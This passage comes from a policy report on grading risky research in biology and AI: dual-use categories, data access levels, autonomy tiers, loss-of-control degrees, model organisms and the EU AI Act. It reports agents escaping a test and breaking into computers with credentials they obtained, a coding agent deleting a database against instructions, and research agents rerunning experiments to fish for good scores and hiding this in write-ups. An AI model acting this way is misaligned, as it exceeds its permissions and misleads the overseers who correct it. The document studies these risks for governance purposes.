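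The 2026 policy does not prohibit purely computational work in biology, including developing AI models and using software to design new biological agents, unless a listed foreign entity is involved. The ordinary rules apply if a proposal includes plans to make or modify a computationally designed agent. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* reports that, instead of a ban, the White House science office will convene a group of agencies to monitor developments where AI and biology overlap.

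This line between designing and making makes some sense, since a design on a computer can't infect anyone and the laboratory trials suggest that the physical work is still a real obstacle. But misuse potential also includes what a result enables other people to do, and someone outside the federal funding system could download a design program and skip the review. The 2024 policy included voluntary guidance that encouraged institutions to assess computational models that could directly enable the design of enhanced pandemic pathogens, and to plan how to share them responsibly. The 2026 policy has no equivalent.

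### Grinbaum and Adomaitis's proposal for language models

In 2023, Grinbaum and Adomaitis made an early attempt to adapt the biological categories to AI. They took seven categories that a US advisory board had drawn up in 2007 and looked for a counterpart to each in research on large language models.

| Biological category | Counterpart for language models |
|---|---|
| Makes an agent more harmful | Produces persuasive disinformation or strengthens cyberattacks |
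| Disrupts immunity | Outpaces countermeasures such as fact-checking and content verification |
| Resists treatment or evades detection | Behaves in ways that are hard to predict, detect or control |
| Spreads or survives more easily | Disguises malicious code or language, and generates text faster than people can check it |
| Infects new hosts | Becomes cheap enough for many more people to misuse |
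| Makes the population more susceptible | Makes people and professions dependent on AI output |
| Creates a new agent or revives an extinct one | Develops new abilities that lead to new harms |

Some of these counterparts fit poorly. A wider host range means more possible victims in biology but more possible attackers in the language-model version, and these are separate terms in the uplift formula. The susceptibility of the population fits better, since people who rely on AI output may well be easier to deceive.

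The larger problem is that the right-hand column describes language models in general. A biologist can use the original categories to separate an experiment that makes a virus spread more easily from one that doesn't. Grinbaum and Adomaitis concluded that powerful generative AI research as a whole should count as dual-use research of concern, but a reviewer can't use a class that contains nearly the whole field to identify which projects need attention. They valued the label partly as a sign that politicians and the public should take the technology seriously.

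Grinbaum and Adomaitis acknowledged three difficulties. Biologists had struggled to apply guidelines that asked them to consider scenarios "highly unlikely but still credible". The benefits of language models were hard to quantify, so nobody could weigh them properly against the risks. The American system works mainly through government grants, which most leading AI developers don't depend on. Their recommendations included tests for deliberate abuse and accidental harm, better training data, watermarks on AI text and clear rules for sharing responsibility. Nearly all of these apply to models and their outputs rather than to the decision whether to start a project.

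Later work has mostly been narrower. Companies test models for particular dangerous abilities, and Raman and colleagues proposed ways to compare the results with a baseline. Another group returned to biology and asked which data could teach a model something dangerous.

### Biosecurity Data Levels

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposed five Biosecurity Data Levels, which classify pathogen datasets by what an AI model could learn from them. The name resembles that of laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales don't correspond, so an experiment at biosafety level 3 won't necessarily produce level 3 data.

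| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Access | Examples of technical safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not covered below, which includes the vast majority of biological data | Open | Optional monitoring |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access | Access logs, alerts for unusual behaviour, download limits |
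| 2 | Traits such as host range, in virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Accredited users | The above, plus hardware keys and hidden watermarks |
| 3 | Traits such as transmissibility, in virus families likely to infect people | Approval for each use | The above, inside a secure research environment |
| 4 | What makes a variant more dangerous than known natural strains, in virus families likely to cause human pandemics | Screening in advance | The above, plus facial recognition and records of where data came from |

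At levels 3 and 4, researchers would run their programs where the data is held, on isolated computers, and could take away only results that had passed a check. Health researchers already use such environments for patient records, for example OpenSAFELY in England, but not for training runs on the scale of large AI models.

Bloomfield and colleagues give three main reasons for classifying data instead of models. First, a model's abilities depend heavily on its training data. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect complex organisms, and the model then did badly at predicting how mutations affect human viruses. Second, many people can now write code and rent computers, but producing good biological data still takes money and expertise. Third, if the most dangerous data are controlled, developers can release models openly with less worry that someone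 will retrain them to cause harm.

Chan and colleagues describe a study in which researchers retrained Evo 2 on data from 110 viruses that infect humans, giving it a modest ability to identify coronavirus variants that escape immunity. This supports the idea that training data affect what a model can do, but also shows that leaving data out of one model achieves little if anyone can add them back later. Controls on models are also hard to impose after release. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis of 57 leading biological AI tools, in which 61.5% of those rated potentially dangerous were fully open source.

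But the proposal covers only newly created data. Material that thousands of laboratories have already copied would stay public, so the levels could slow the growth of dangerous abilities without removing those that existing data support. The levels are also based on the assumption that measurements of what a virus does are much more useful to a model than its genetic sequence alone. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already predict how well viruses will do from sequences alone. If models can learn enough that way, a lot of the data now in level 1 might belong in a higher level, and the levels would need revision.

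Bloomfield and colleagues propose that an independent board write the detailed rules, which would also bind privately funded scientists. Researchers would classify their data before collecting them, a committee would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline, and researchers could appeal. Restrictions would lapse for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, because sharing data quickly saves lives then.

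They criticise existing policy for using the phrase "reasonably anticipated", which they consider too vague for local reviewers, yet each of the four restricted levels in their own draft covers data "reasonably anticipated to enable an AI system" to learn something. They intend the board to replace this wording with exact virus families, data types and quantities. Until it does, a laboratory would be making much the same guess as before, and would also have to predict what a model will learn.

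### When nobody can predict the result

The main objection to grading misuse potential in advance is that researchers often don't know what an experiment will yield, and finding out is frequently why they run it. AI research has the same problem, since a model can acquire abilities during training that nobody planned. A result can also be misused in ways far from its intended purpose. Chan and colleagues cite a drug discovery model that normally avoided toxic molecules. When researchers reversed its objective, it listed tens of thousands of candidate poisons within hours.

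The standard reply is that a project's class can change as results arrive. Under the 2026 US policy, a researcher whose work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research must stop immediately and notify both the institution and the funder within 24 hours. Suppose, extending the invented example, that a project has a 5% chance of producing the paper that adds 200 deaths a year. Its expected harm at the start is 10 deaths a year, well under a threshold of 100, so it begins in a low class. If the dangerous result appears, the estimate rises to 200 and restrictions follow. Nineteen out of twenty such projects would continue without interruption, and nobody would have to predict which one needed to be stopped.

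Waiting for results before assigning a high risk class works well when the results stay inside the laboratory until someone has looked at them. It works much less well when results leave the laboratory immediately, as OpenAI learned when its model posted a training recipe on a public site. It also fails when the first sign of danger is the harm itself, for example when a new pathogen escapes. Such work needs a high class from the beginning, even if a bad result seems unlikely.

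Reviewing results as they arrive also depends on someone recognising the danger. The researcher is usually best placed to do so, and has the most to lose from a halt. The U.S. Government tries to correct for this by penalising failure to recognise and report unexpected results, but the penalty may also discourage researchers from working anywhere near the boundary.

The timing of reviews is also a problem. The 2026 policy requires institutions to re-examine approved projects at least once a year, in addition to the researcher's own continuous checks, but a year is far too long when a program can produce thousands of dangerous designs in an afternoon. For AI research, it would be better to review projects before each step that nobody can reverse, such as sharing a dataset, releasing a model or publishing a paper, and to withhold results where necessary. The objection is therefore strong if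 a project keeps the class it first receives, but considerably weaker if reviewers check the class again before each of these steps.

### Fixed lists or open-ended judgement

With a fixed list, a researcher can check in a minute whether a pathogen is one of the 15 in the 2014 policy, and two institutions will nearly always agree on the answer. But nobody can list an organism that doesn't exist yet, and listing an organism doesn't show what a researcher intends to do with it.

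Tuberculosis shows how much the choice can matter. The 2024 policy explicitly left the tuberculosis bacterium off the list for Category 1. The 2025 order had no list, and its test was mostly about an experiment's outcome. According to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news site's republication of a magazine report, the government suspended 40 projects in 2025 as possible dangerous gain-of-function research, and about half were related to tuberculosis. Critics objected that the disease spreads slowly and is treatable. But an experiment that makes the bacterium drug-resistant fits the order's wording, so the officials weren't necessarily misreading it.

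The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch has long wanted stricter control of this research. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in the New York Times that he gave the 2024 policy an A minus and called it "a lot clearer and more specific" in many ways than the old guidance. He was less sure about the 2026 policy that replaced it. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes him as saying that its implementation could "range from too permissive to too restrictive". ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from the federal health preparedness office, says the 2026 policy replaces subjective rules with "a single, clear standard". That claim is hard to accept while so much depends on undefined phrases like "substantial risk".

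AI research has no equivalent of a pathogen list. A scheme could list topics, such as training agents to hack or collecting level 4 data, but a general improvement in training methods might give more uplift than anything on the list. Reviewers using open-ended judgement could catch such an improvement if they understood the method and had the time.

The best arrangement is probably a list that triggers review automatically, with reviewers also able to call in work that isn't on it. The 2024 policy came fairly close, with a list for Category 1 and a broader test for Category 2. It called for considering updates to its lists at least every two years. That may be often enough for bacteria, but a list of dangerous AI topics would probably need revising every few months.

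## Grading autonomy and loss of control

Unlike misuse, loss of control doesn't require anyone who wants to do harm, so estimating how much a project would help an attacker is little use for grading this risk. Most schemes grade a system's autonomy instead, because a system that acts alone is usually harder to correct. But "autonomy" can mean what a system could do alone or what people permit it to do alone, and neither determines whether people could still stop it.

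### Capability, permission and control

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without its user's involvement. Autonomy in this sense is the developer's choice, so a very capable agent can have little of it. An agent that can do almost nothing can also be highly autonomous. Feng and colleagues give the hypothetical example of an agent whose only tool is a calculator but which runs constantly in the background, doing large numbers of sums unsupervised.

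High autonomy need not mean loss of control. Nobody approves the calculator agent's individual sums, but its owner can switch it off at any time and it cannot prevent this. By contrast, the author of a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, may be unable to stop it, even though the worm can be very simple and the owners of the infected machines never permitted it to do anything.

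*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, separates permissions from "affordances", the opportunities to act that a system's surroundings provide. An agent may be able to reach a social media site and read posts but not be permitted to publish any. If nothing blocks it from publishing, though, that restriction is only an instruction.

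| Case | What it could do alone | What people permitted | Could people stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator agent | Arithmetic | Running unsupervised | Yes, at any time |
| Strong coding agent that must ask before each step | Long software projects | Nothing without approval | Yes, if the user reads the requests properly |
| OpenAI's agents in July 2026 | Break into other organisations' computers | Hacking tasks inside an isolated test | Yes, but only once somebody had noticed and understood |
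| Computer worm | Copy itself | Nothing | Often only by cleaning every infected machine |

OpenAI's case is the most instructive because an off switch was available throughout, but the people who could have used it didn't understand the early signs. A reviewer therefore has to check whether there is an off switch, who is watching, and what they would recognise as a problem.

### The Future of Life Institute's risk tiers

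The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, proposed five risk tiers for AI systems in *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025). Some of the requirements begin at training, so the scheme also covers part of the research stage. The Institute wants the standards to be legally binding.

Tiers 0 to 3 depend on autonomy, generality and intelligence, which the Institute considers the three ingredients of artificial general intelligence (AGI). A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out tasks with many steps, or take complex actions in the world, without significant human oversight, as self-driving cars and trading bots do. It has strong generality if it has a wide range of uses, including tasks it was not specifically trained for, and a significant ability to learn new ones. It has strong intelligence if it matches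 human experts at the tasks it does best, and a general system must match them across a broad range of tasks.

A system's tier is the number of properties in which it is strong, except for tier 4, which depends on computing power. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is strong only in intelligence, so it belongs in tier 1. OpenAI's o3, a language model announced in late 2024, is strong in generality and intelligence, so it belongs in tier 2.

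| Tier | What puts a system in it | Required for training | Required for deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Safety audits by national authorities wherever people can use the system, including adversarial tests with and without access to its inner workings |
| RT2 | Strong in two | Registration with the national authority responsible for the laboratory | Approval by national authorities of a company assessment that puts the risk of major harm below an authorised level |
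| RT3 | Strong in all three | Advance approval of a safety and security plan by the authority responsible for the laboratory | Certification by national authorities of a mathematical proof that the system meets its specifications, including cybersecurity, controllability, a kill switch that nobody can remove, and robustness to malicious use |
| RT4 | More than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations in training, or more than 10²⁰ per second in use | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap |

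A computer running at the tier 4 speed limit would take about 116 days to reach the training limit.

Counting is easy, but it treats the three properties as interchangeable. The Institute lists MuZero, a program that learns to play games, as strong in both generality and intelligence. That puts it in tier 2 with o3, with the same duty to register. A self-driving car that matched expert drivers would also be in tier 2. These three systems seem unlikely to pose similar risks of loss of control.

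Autonomy is also the property that developers can most easily add after training. If they connect a tier 2 language model to tools and to a program that keeps it working until it finishes a task, it may become strong in all three properties. A laboratory could therefore register a tier 2 training run and have a tier 3 system a week later without any more training. The authority would never have approved a safety plan, because none was required at the time of training.

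Whether people could stop a system doesn't affect its tier. The Institute instead makes controllability a condition of deployment, probably rightly, since otherwise a developer could get into a lower tier by promising an off switch. Tier 3 requires a proof showing, among other things, that the system will never resist being turned off. The Institute hoped that AI would soon write verifiable software to replace neural networks, whose behaviour nobody can verify. AI has since become very good at mathematical proofs, but somebody would first have to state mathematically what "never resist" means for a large neural network on the open internet. Many of today's agents would probably count as strong in all three properties, so for now the tier 3 condition would amount to a ban on deploying them.

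Tier 2 has a milder version of this problem. The Institute compares the tier with nuclear power in the United States, where a plant needs a study estimating the yearly risk of a meltdown at below one in a million. AI developers have no record for a new model comparable to the decades of operating records that reactor engineers can draw on.

### Scales based on the user's role

Feng and colleagues grade autonomy by what is left for the user to do. The user can be a person or another AI system.

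| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request | Plan and direct everything |
| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user | Edit the agent's work or take it over |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for expertise and preferences | Pause the agent and request changes, but perhaps not take over |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone unless it gets stuck or reaches a consequential action | Approve, refuse or supply something missing, such as a password |
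| 5 | Observer | Makes every decision | Read the activity log and use an emergency off switch |

The paper illustrates all five levels of autonomy with the same model, tools and request, which is for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy. At level 1, the user plans the research, and the agent suggests search terms and summarises documents when asked. At level 4, the agent chooses the sources and the analysis, and interrupts the user only for things like a login. At level 5, it delivers a finished report with data analysis.

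The Institute's tiers mainly measure what a system can do, so a reviewer might well put this model in the same tier at every level of the user-role scale. The tiers are more useful for deciding whether a laboratory should train the model at all, while the user-role scale is more useful for deciding how to run it during an experiment, when the researcher can choose between approving each action and reading a log the next morning. But a researcher can change the level in a minute by altering a setting, so a risk class based on the level needs checking more often than one based on the model.

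Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates" to keep track of this. An outside body would test the agent and certify the highest level at which it may operate with particular tools in a particular environment. The developer would have to renew the certificate after adding a tool. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five levels for agents that organisations build internally, with stricter governance at higher levels.

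Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's level by running it on a set of tasks with no help, then adding more help until its success rate reaches a chosen threshold. This partly undoes their separation of autonomy from capability, because an agent that needs a lot of help may be designed to wait for the user or may just be bad at the tasks.

Level 4 is not necessarily much safer than level 5. If a user approves everything without reading it, requiring approval before an agent can do something harmful adds little protection. Feng and colleagues recognise this risk of "rubber stamping" and that a misaligned agent could exploit it. They suggest that developing level 5 agents may be justified in a closed environment, where the agent's actions can't affect the outside world. OpenAI's tests in July 2026 were supposed to be closed in this way, so a reviewer should want evidence that the isolation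 works before accepting it as a reason for level 5.

Other scales use confusingly similar names. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) presents the user-role scale of Feng and colleagues alongside a 2023 scale that describes the role of the AI. Level 2 of the 2023 scale is "AI as a consultant", which helps only when a person calls on it. On the user-role scale, the consultant is the user, and the agent is in charge. A research plan that uses the phrase "consultant-level autonomy" should therefore name the scale.

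### How independently agents can do AI research

Reviewers concerned with loss of control pay particular attention to whether an agent could carry out AI research by itself. Agents already do much of the engineering. There is less evidence on whole research projects, and most of the evidence from 2026 shows agents falling short.

The research group Epoch AI tested whether agents could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The published method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its previous mistakes. Epoch AI gave two models that had never seen the paper on this method, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, 3,000 hours of processor time each and asked them to improve on a strong existing method without internet access.

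On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but its method made training much slower, and adjusting for that reduces the figure to 15%. Even this gain seems to have come from methods the model had already learned. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs, so that chance would eventually produce a good score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model). Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all.

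Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, were probably trained on the paper and showed signs of having memorized it. Astra got the highest score of all by partly rebuilding the human method, but neither model matched the original result. The agents evidently had trouble carrying out a known idea too, so a lack of ideas doesn't fully explain the poor scores. The test covered only one invention, and the agents might have done much better or worse on another.

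In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days and $3,000 for model use, plus computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. The agents did all the engineering unaided, but the researchers firmly rejected both of their papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

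The agents began with research directions much like those of the human authors. They dismissed their hypotheses based on small or artificial datasets, dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours, and finished with over half their model budget unspent. When automated reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing course. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in nearly all the same ways. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, but Kirgis and colleagues consider the work too poor for such a bias to explain the result.

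Agents do far better when a computer can score each attempt. Kirgis and colleagues list several cases in which agents beat human experts at improving a fixed measure, such as how fast a small language model trains. OpenAI has also given agents real development work. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller OpenAI model, Luna, from a fairly vague instruction. (Post-training is the later part of training, which shapes how a model behaves.) OpenAI said Sol's work saved its researchers several weeks.

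Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports that five models fell below the target on 25 machine-learning research challenges when given 12 hours and freedom to design their own experiments and measures. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR, measured how much a model helps people. Participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster, using whichever of two models METR had randomly assigned to them. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with the older Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. A model could help this much and still be unable to finish a project alone, so the result belongs under capability and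 provides little evidence about independence.

The best-documented failures involve models that their developers have since replaced, and Owen and Bye stress that scores have risen quickly. An agent's failure in August is therefore a poor reason to put a project in a low risk class today.

### Why this ability is a warning sign

An agent that could do AI research well might help build a better successor, which could then do the research better still. If that loop became fast enough, models would gain abilities faster than people could test them, and a risk class would be out of date soon after anyone assigned it. The Decoder quotes Anthropic as saying in June 2026 that full self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its successor without human help, had not happened yet but "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

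Research agents also do unusually sensitive work. They may edit training code, choose training data or maintain monitors for other models, so a mistake or a hidden aim could pass into later systems. For reasons like these, Stix and colleagues count AI research and development as a high-stakes setting, along with the military and critical infrastructure. Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) describes the automation of this work as a leading hypothesis about how loss of control could happen. This automation is also a convenient warning sign for companies to track, because they can compare an agent with their own researchers. Several companies have made it a threshold in their safety frameworks.

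A system's score on a research test is only a sign of how hard it would be to control. An excellent research agent might accept every correction and stop whenever somebody told it to. A system can also cause trouble without being good at research, as OpenAI's agents did in July when they broke into computers. A low score is therefore weak reassurance about control in general.

How reassuring a score of 15% is about the feedback loop depends on what limits AI progress. If the limit is original ideas and good judgement, agents at that level won't speed progress up much. If it is mostly engineering and the number of experiments people can run, the loop may have started already. METR's estimate in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI help, fits the second possibility better.

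The misleading write-ups are a concern on either view. For now they slow the loop, because people must check every result. But overseers depend on honest reports, and an agent that hides failed experiments makes itself harder to correct even if it never leaves its test environment.

### The Loss of Control Playbook

Stix and colleagues wanted a definition of loss of control that governments could use, and found that the existing ones differ. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Read literally, that includes a model that cheats on a test. The definition in the *International AI Safety Report* requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control", which excludes nearly everything that has happened so far. Definitions from other industries didn't help either. In aviation, for example, the term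 can mean an aircraft leaving its flight path or a pilot losing contact with a drone.

Stix and colleagues searched 130 works by academics, think tanks and government agencies for passages that explained in some detail how an AI system could bring about an outcome. They kept the 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions of loss of control. Only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage. They took six of these estimates from existing research and made rough calculations for the other six.

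They placed the 12 on a graph with two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how difficult it is to interrupt the harm, including both the system's further actions and whatever process it has already set off. Each axis runs from 0 to 100 on a logarithmic scale, using economic damage as a stand-in:

score = 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

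Damage of $30 billion, the smallest among the 12 scenarios, scores about 71. The graph's two boundaries produce three degrees.

| Degree | Meaning | Imagined cases | Real cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, fairly easy to contain | None of the 12 | A coding agent deleted a company's database after instructions to change nothing; OpenAI's Operator agent bought something when its user had asked only for the cheapest option |
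| Bounded loss of control | Great harm, difficult and perhaps very costly to contain, but possible | 8 of the 12, including power cuts, pandemics and war | None that Stix and colleagues knew of |
| Strict loss of control | The greatest possible harm, and permanent | 4 of the 12, all human extinction | None |

The lower boundary is $1.4 billion, or a score of 62. Stix and colleagues got this figure by adjusting a $1 billion threshold for inflation. The threshold comes from a 2011 US government assessment, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least that much. The upper boundary is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. In one of the Bounded scenarios, an AI system locks administrators out of critical computer systems, and work at hospitals and ports slows drastically. People eventually get the systems offline, but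 recovery is slow.

Stix and colleagues don't count Deviation as loss of control, partly because none of the concrete scenarios fell below the lower boundary. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because people who write detailed scenarios about AI are mostly interested in disasters, and few would write one about a deleted database. The filter for economic estimates may also have favoured extinction scenarios, since Stix and colleagues note that the cost of extinction is unusually simple to calculate.

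A larger weakness is that the graph gives every scenario the same score for severity and persistence, because Stix and colleagues had no separate data on persistence and used the same dollar figure for both axes. The graph therefore can't show an event that is severe but brief, or one that is mild but impossible to end. The flash crash of 2010, for example, would score about 81 for severity if the $1 trillion it wiped off share prices were counted, but it lasted only minutes. A harmless worm that nobody could remove would score low for severity and high for persistence. Persistence is arguably the more useful axis for grading research, because it is more closely related to whether people could still stop the system.

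The incidents of 2026 are hard to classify. No published estimate puts the damage from OpenAI's escaped agents near $1.4 billion, so by cost they were Deviations. But Deviations are supposed to be easy to contain, and the intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal went unnoticed for weeks. Stix and colleagues allow for this. They say that loss of control can develop gradually without people noticing, and suggest that some Deviations may be early warnings of something worse.

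The three degrees classify events, so a reviewer can't apply them directly to a project that hasn't started. One option is to ask which degree the worst plausible outcome would reach, and then make that outcome less likely. Stix and colleagues recommend examining the setting in which the system works, removing every affordance the task doesn't need, and keeping permissions for the rest to a minimum.

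They chose these external factors because researchers don't agree on which abilities lead to loss of control, or on how much of each would be dangerous. Those questions are still open, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists assessing loss-of-control risk among its priorities. External factors are easier to check, since a reviewer can go through a list of permissions in an afternoon. However, tight restrictions make an agent less useful. The main limitation of this approach is that a capable system may acquire access that nobody gave it, as OpenAI's agents did when they obtained credentials.

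### Model organisms

In AI safety, a model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately given a flaw, such as deceptive behaviour, to study it. The name comes from biology, where scientists study fruit flies and mice to learn about other species. Research on AI model organisms is hard to classify because researchers create the hazard on purpose, usually to make AI safer.

Researchers distinguish three types of model organism. Worst-case model organisms are for testing safety methods, so researchers make the flaw as hard to find or contain as they can. For instance, they might make a model conceal an ability to see whether testers can uncover it. With natural model organisms, researchers make a fairly realistic change to ordinary training and observe whether a flaw emerges. This is how they learned that training a model on one narrow task can make it misbehave in unrelated ones.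 With constructed model organisms, researchers deliberately give a model the feared property, such as a hidden goal, to learn how it would behave. They do this by methods that no developer would use for a product.

The case for this work is that researchers need something to test safety methods on. If a developer's checks find no deception in a new model, either there is none or the checks don't work, and the developer can't tell which without trying the checks on a model known to be deceptive. If developers wait for a real example, it could do damage before they find it.

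However, model organisms can show only that a failure is possible, not that it won't happen, no matter how many are built. Worst-case models are reassuring only if they are harder to deal with than the natural problem, and some researchers think this has been hoped for more than shown. Constructed models may also differ from naturally flawed ones in ways that matter. Researchers can be more confident in a result if several teams produce the same flaw by independent methods and see the same behaviour, but this requires creating more flawed models.

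The safety worry is that a flawed model could leak, a colleague could deploy it without knowing about the flaw, or a publication could help someone reproduce it. Constructed model organisms, which are models deliberately made dangerous so that researchers can study them, attract the most concern because making them resembles gain-of-function research on viruses.

None of the schemes in this section handles such models well. The Future of Life Institute's tiers don't account for a model's flaws, so a small deceptive model might be in tier 0. On the user-role scale, a model's level depends on how the researcher runs it. The Playbook's degrees don't apply until something has gone wrong. All three leave out propensity, meaning what a system tends to do as opposed to what it can do or is allowed to do, even though propensity is what the researchers have changed.

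Adding propensity as a criterion and then putting every deliberately flawed model in the top class would be a mistake, though. A small model with a hidden goal, on a computer with no network connection, can do very little to pursue it. Heavy restrictions on such a model would mostly reduce testing of the methods meant to catch the dangerous cases. But the same flaw in a frontier model with tools and internet access could justify the strictest precautions a laboratory has.

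A reasonable rule could follow the 2026 US policy on biological research, which bans funding for work that seeks a dangerous outcome only if the work could also seriously harm society. Applied to AI, the second condition would cover powerful, connected models but not small, isolated ones. A reviewer would grade the experiment by the model's abilities and access, and raise the class if the flaw would make the model resist correction. This would also work for natural model organisms, because researchers know the model's abilities and access beforehand, even though nobody knows which flaw will emerge.

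The outputs then need their own risk classes. A paper on how well a detection method worked may be fine to publish in full, even if access to the flawed model and the data used to produce it is restricted. Someone outside the team should probably decide what to release, since researchers have an interest in sharing everything that would let others confirm their result.

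## Legal risk and the legal status of research

Legal risk, unlike misuse and loss of control, need not involve danger to people. A team that trains a weak model on a million pirated books, for example, could face a ruinous lawsuit. Very dangerous work can also be legal because no legislature has considered it yet.

A reviewer has to find out whether any law regulates the research itself, whether anything the system does during it breaks a law, and who would be liable if it did. For example, most places don't require a licence to test how well an agent hacks. If the agent then breaks into a stranger's computer, that would be a crime if a person did it, but a court can't convict software, and the developers may not have known about the break-in. They might still owe the stranger compensation if they were careless.

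Legal risk therefore works badly as a third domain beside misuse and loss of control. The agent's break-in involves both loss of control and legal risk, so a reviewer limited to one label would overlook either the need for isolation or the need for a lawyer. It is better to record each project's legal risk separately, whatever its domain. The record should name the countries involved, since an experiment can be lawful in one and unlawful in another.

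### The EU AI Act and its research exemptions

The best-known legal risk classes are those of the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. The Act classifies AI systems mostly by what people use them for.

| Class | Examples | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Scraping faces from the internet to build a recognition database; reading emotions at work | A ban, with some exceptions |
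| High-risk systems | Programs that rank job applicants | Requirements that the provider must meet before marketing the system |
| Systems with transparency duties | Chatbots; deepfake generators | People must be able to tell that AI is involved |
| Everything else | Spam filters | Almost no duties |

General-purpose models have their own classification because they have no single use to sort them by. The strictest class is for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). Providers of such models must run adversarial tests and report serious incidents.

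None of these classes is for research, which the Act exempts in two ways. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and put into service only for scientific research, for as long as that remains their sole purpose. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on any system or model, including commercial ones, until the system or model goes on the market or into service. A university that builds a model purely to study how models learn can rely on Article 2(6) even while using it. A company developing a chatbot for sale can rely only on Article 2(8), which stops applying when the chatbot reaches the market.

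Article 2(8) also has an exception. According to AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, it reads, "Testing in real world conditions shall not be covered by that exclusion." A company that tests its program for ranking job applicants with invented applications has no duties under the Act, but it generally needs approval from the authorities before testing the program on real applicants.

Exempt research must still comply with other EU law, including data protection law. A project can therefore fall outside the AI Act and still break the law when it collects data.

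Internal use is harder to classify because the Act never mentions it by name. But putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". Pistillo (2025), of Apollo Research, argues in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that a company does this when it gives its own staff a model to work with. On this reading, Article 2(8) stops applying when internal use begins, and only a model built and used purely for science stays exempt. Pistillo accepts that the question is still open.

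A lot then depends on what counts as scientific research. The Act contrasts it with product-oriented research but defines neither. Pistillo borrows a distinction from EU chemicals law, in which scientific research uses less than a tonne of a substance a year under controlled conditions, while product-oriented research can involve a pilot plant or full-scale production. By analogy, a small, isolated experiment would count as scientific research, but using a model to help build a company's next product would not.

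This analogy is only suggestive, because AI research has no obvious equivalent of a tonne. Pistillo notes that other scholars have looked instead to EU data protection law, which counts applied and privately funded research as scientific. Another passage in the AI Act's preamble weakens the argument further. It exempts a company's own model from the general-purpose duties if the company uses it only for internal processes that don't affect people's rights and aren't essential to what it offers customers. Until a court decides, it is unclear whether writing the code for the next model is "essential" in this sense.

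### How the code of practice reaches back into development

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a set of voluntary commitments that providers can use to show they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter names four systemic risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation. It also lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. Signatories promise to assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, including development before it reaches the market, and to continue development only if they judge the risks acceptable. A company that has signed can therefore have duties during a training run, a stage that Article 2(8) seems to exempt.

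But the code works backwards from a model that the Act covers. If a company never markets a research model, and internal use doesn't count as putting it into service, there is no covered model. The code also has little legal force. Schwab and colleagues point out that it binds only its signatories and that following it does not create a legal presumption of compliance.

### What changed in 2026

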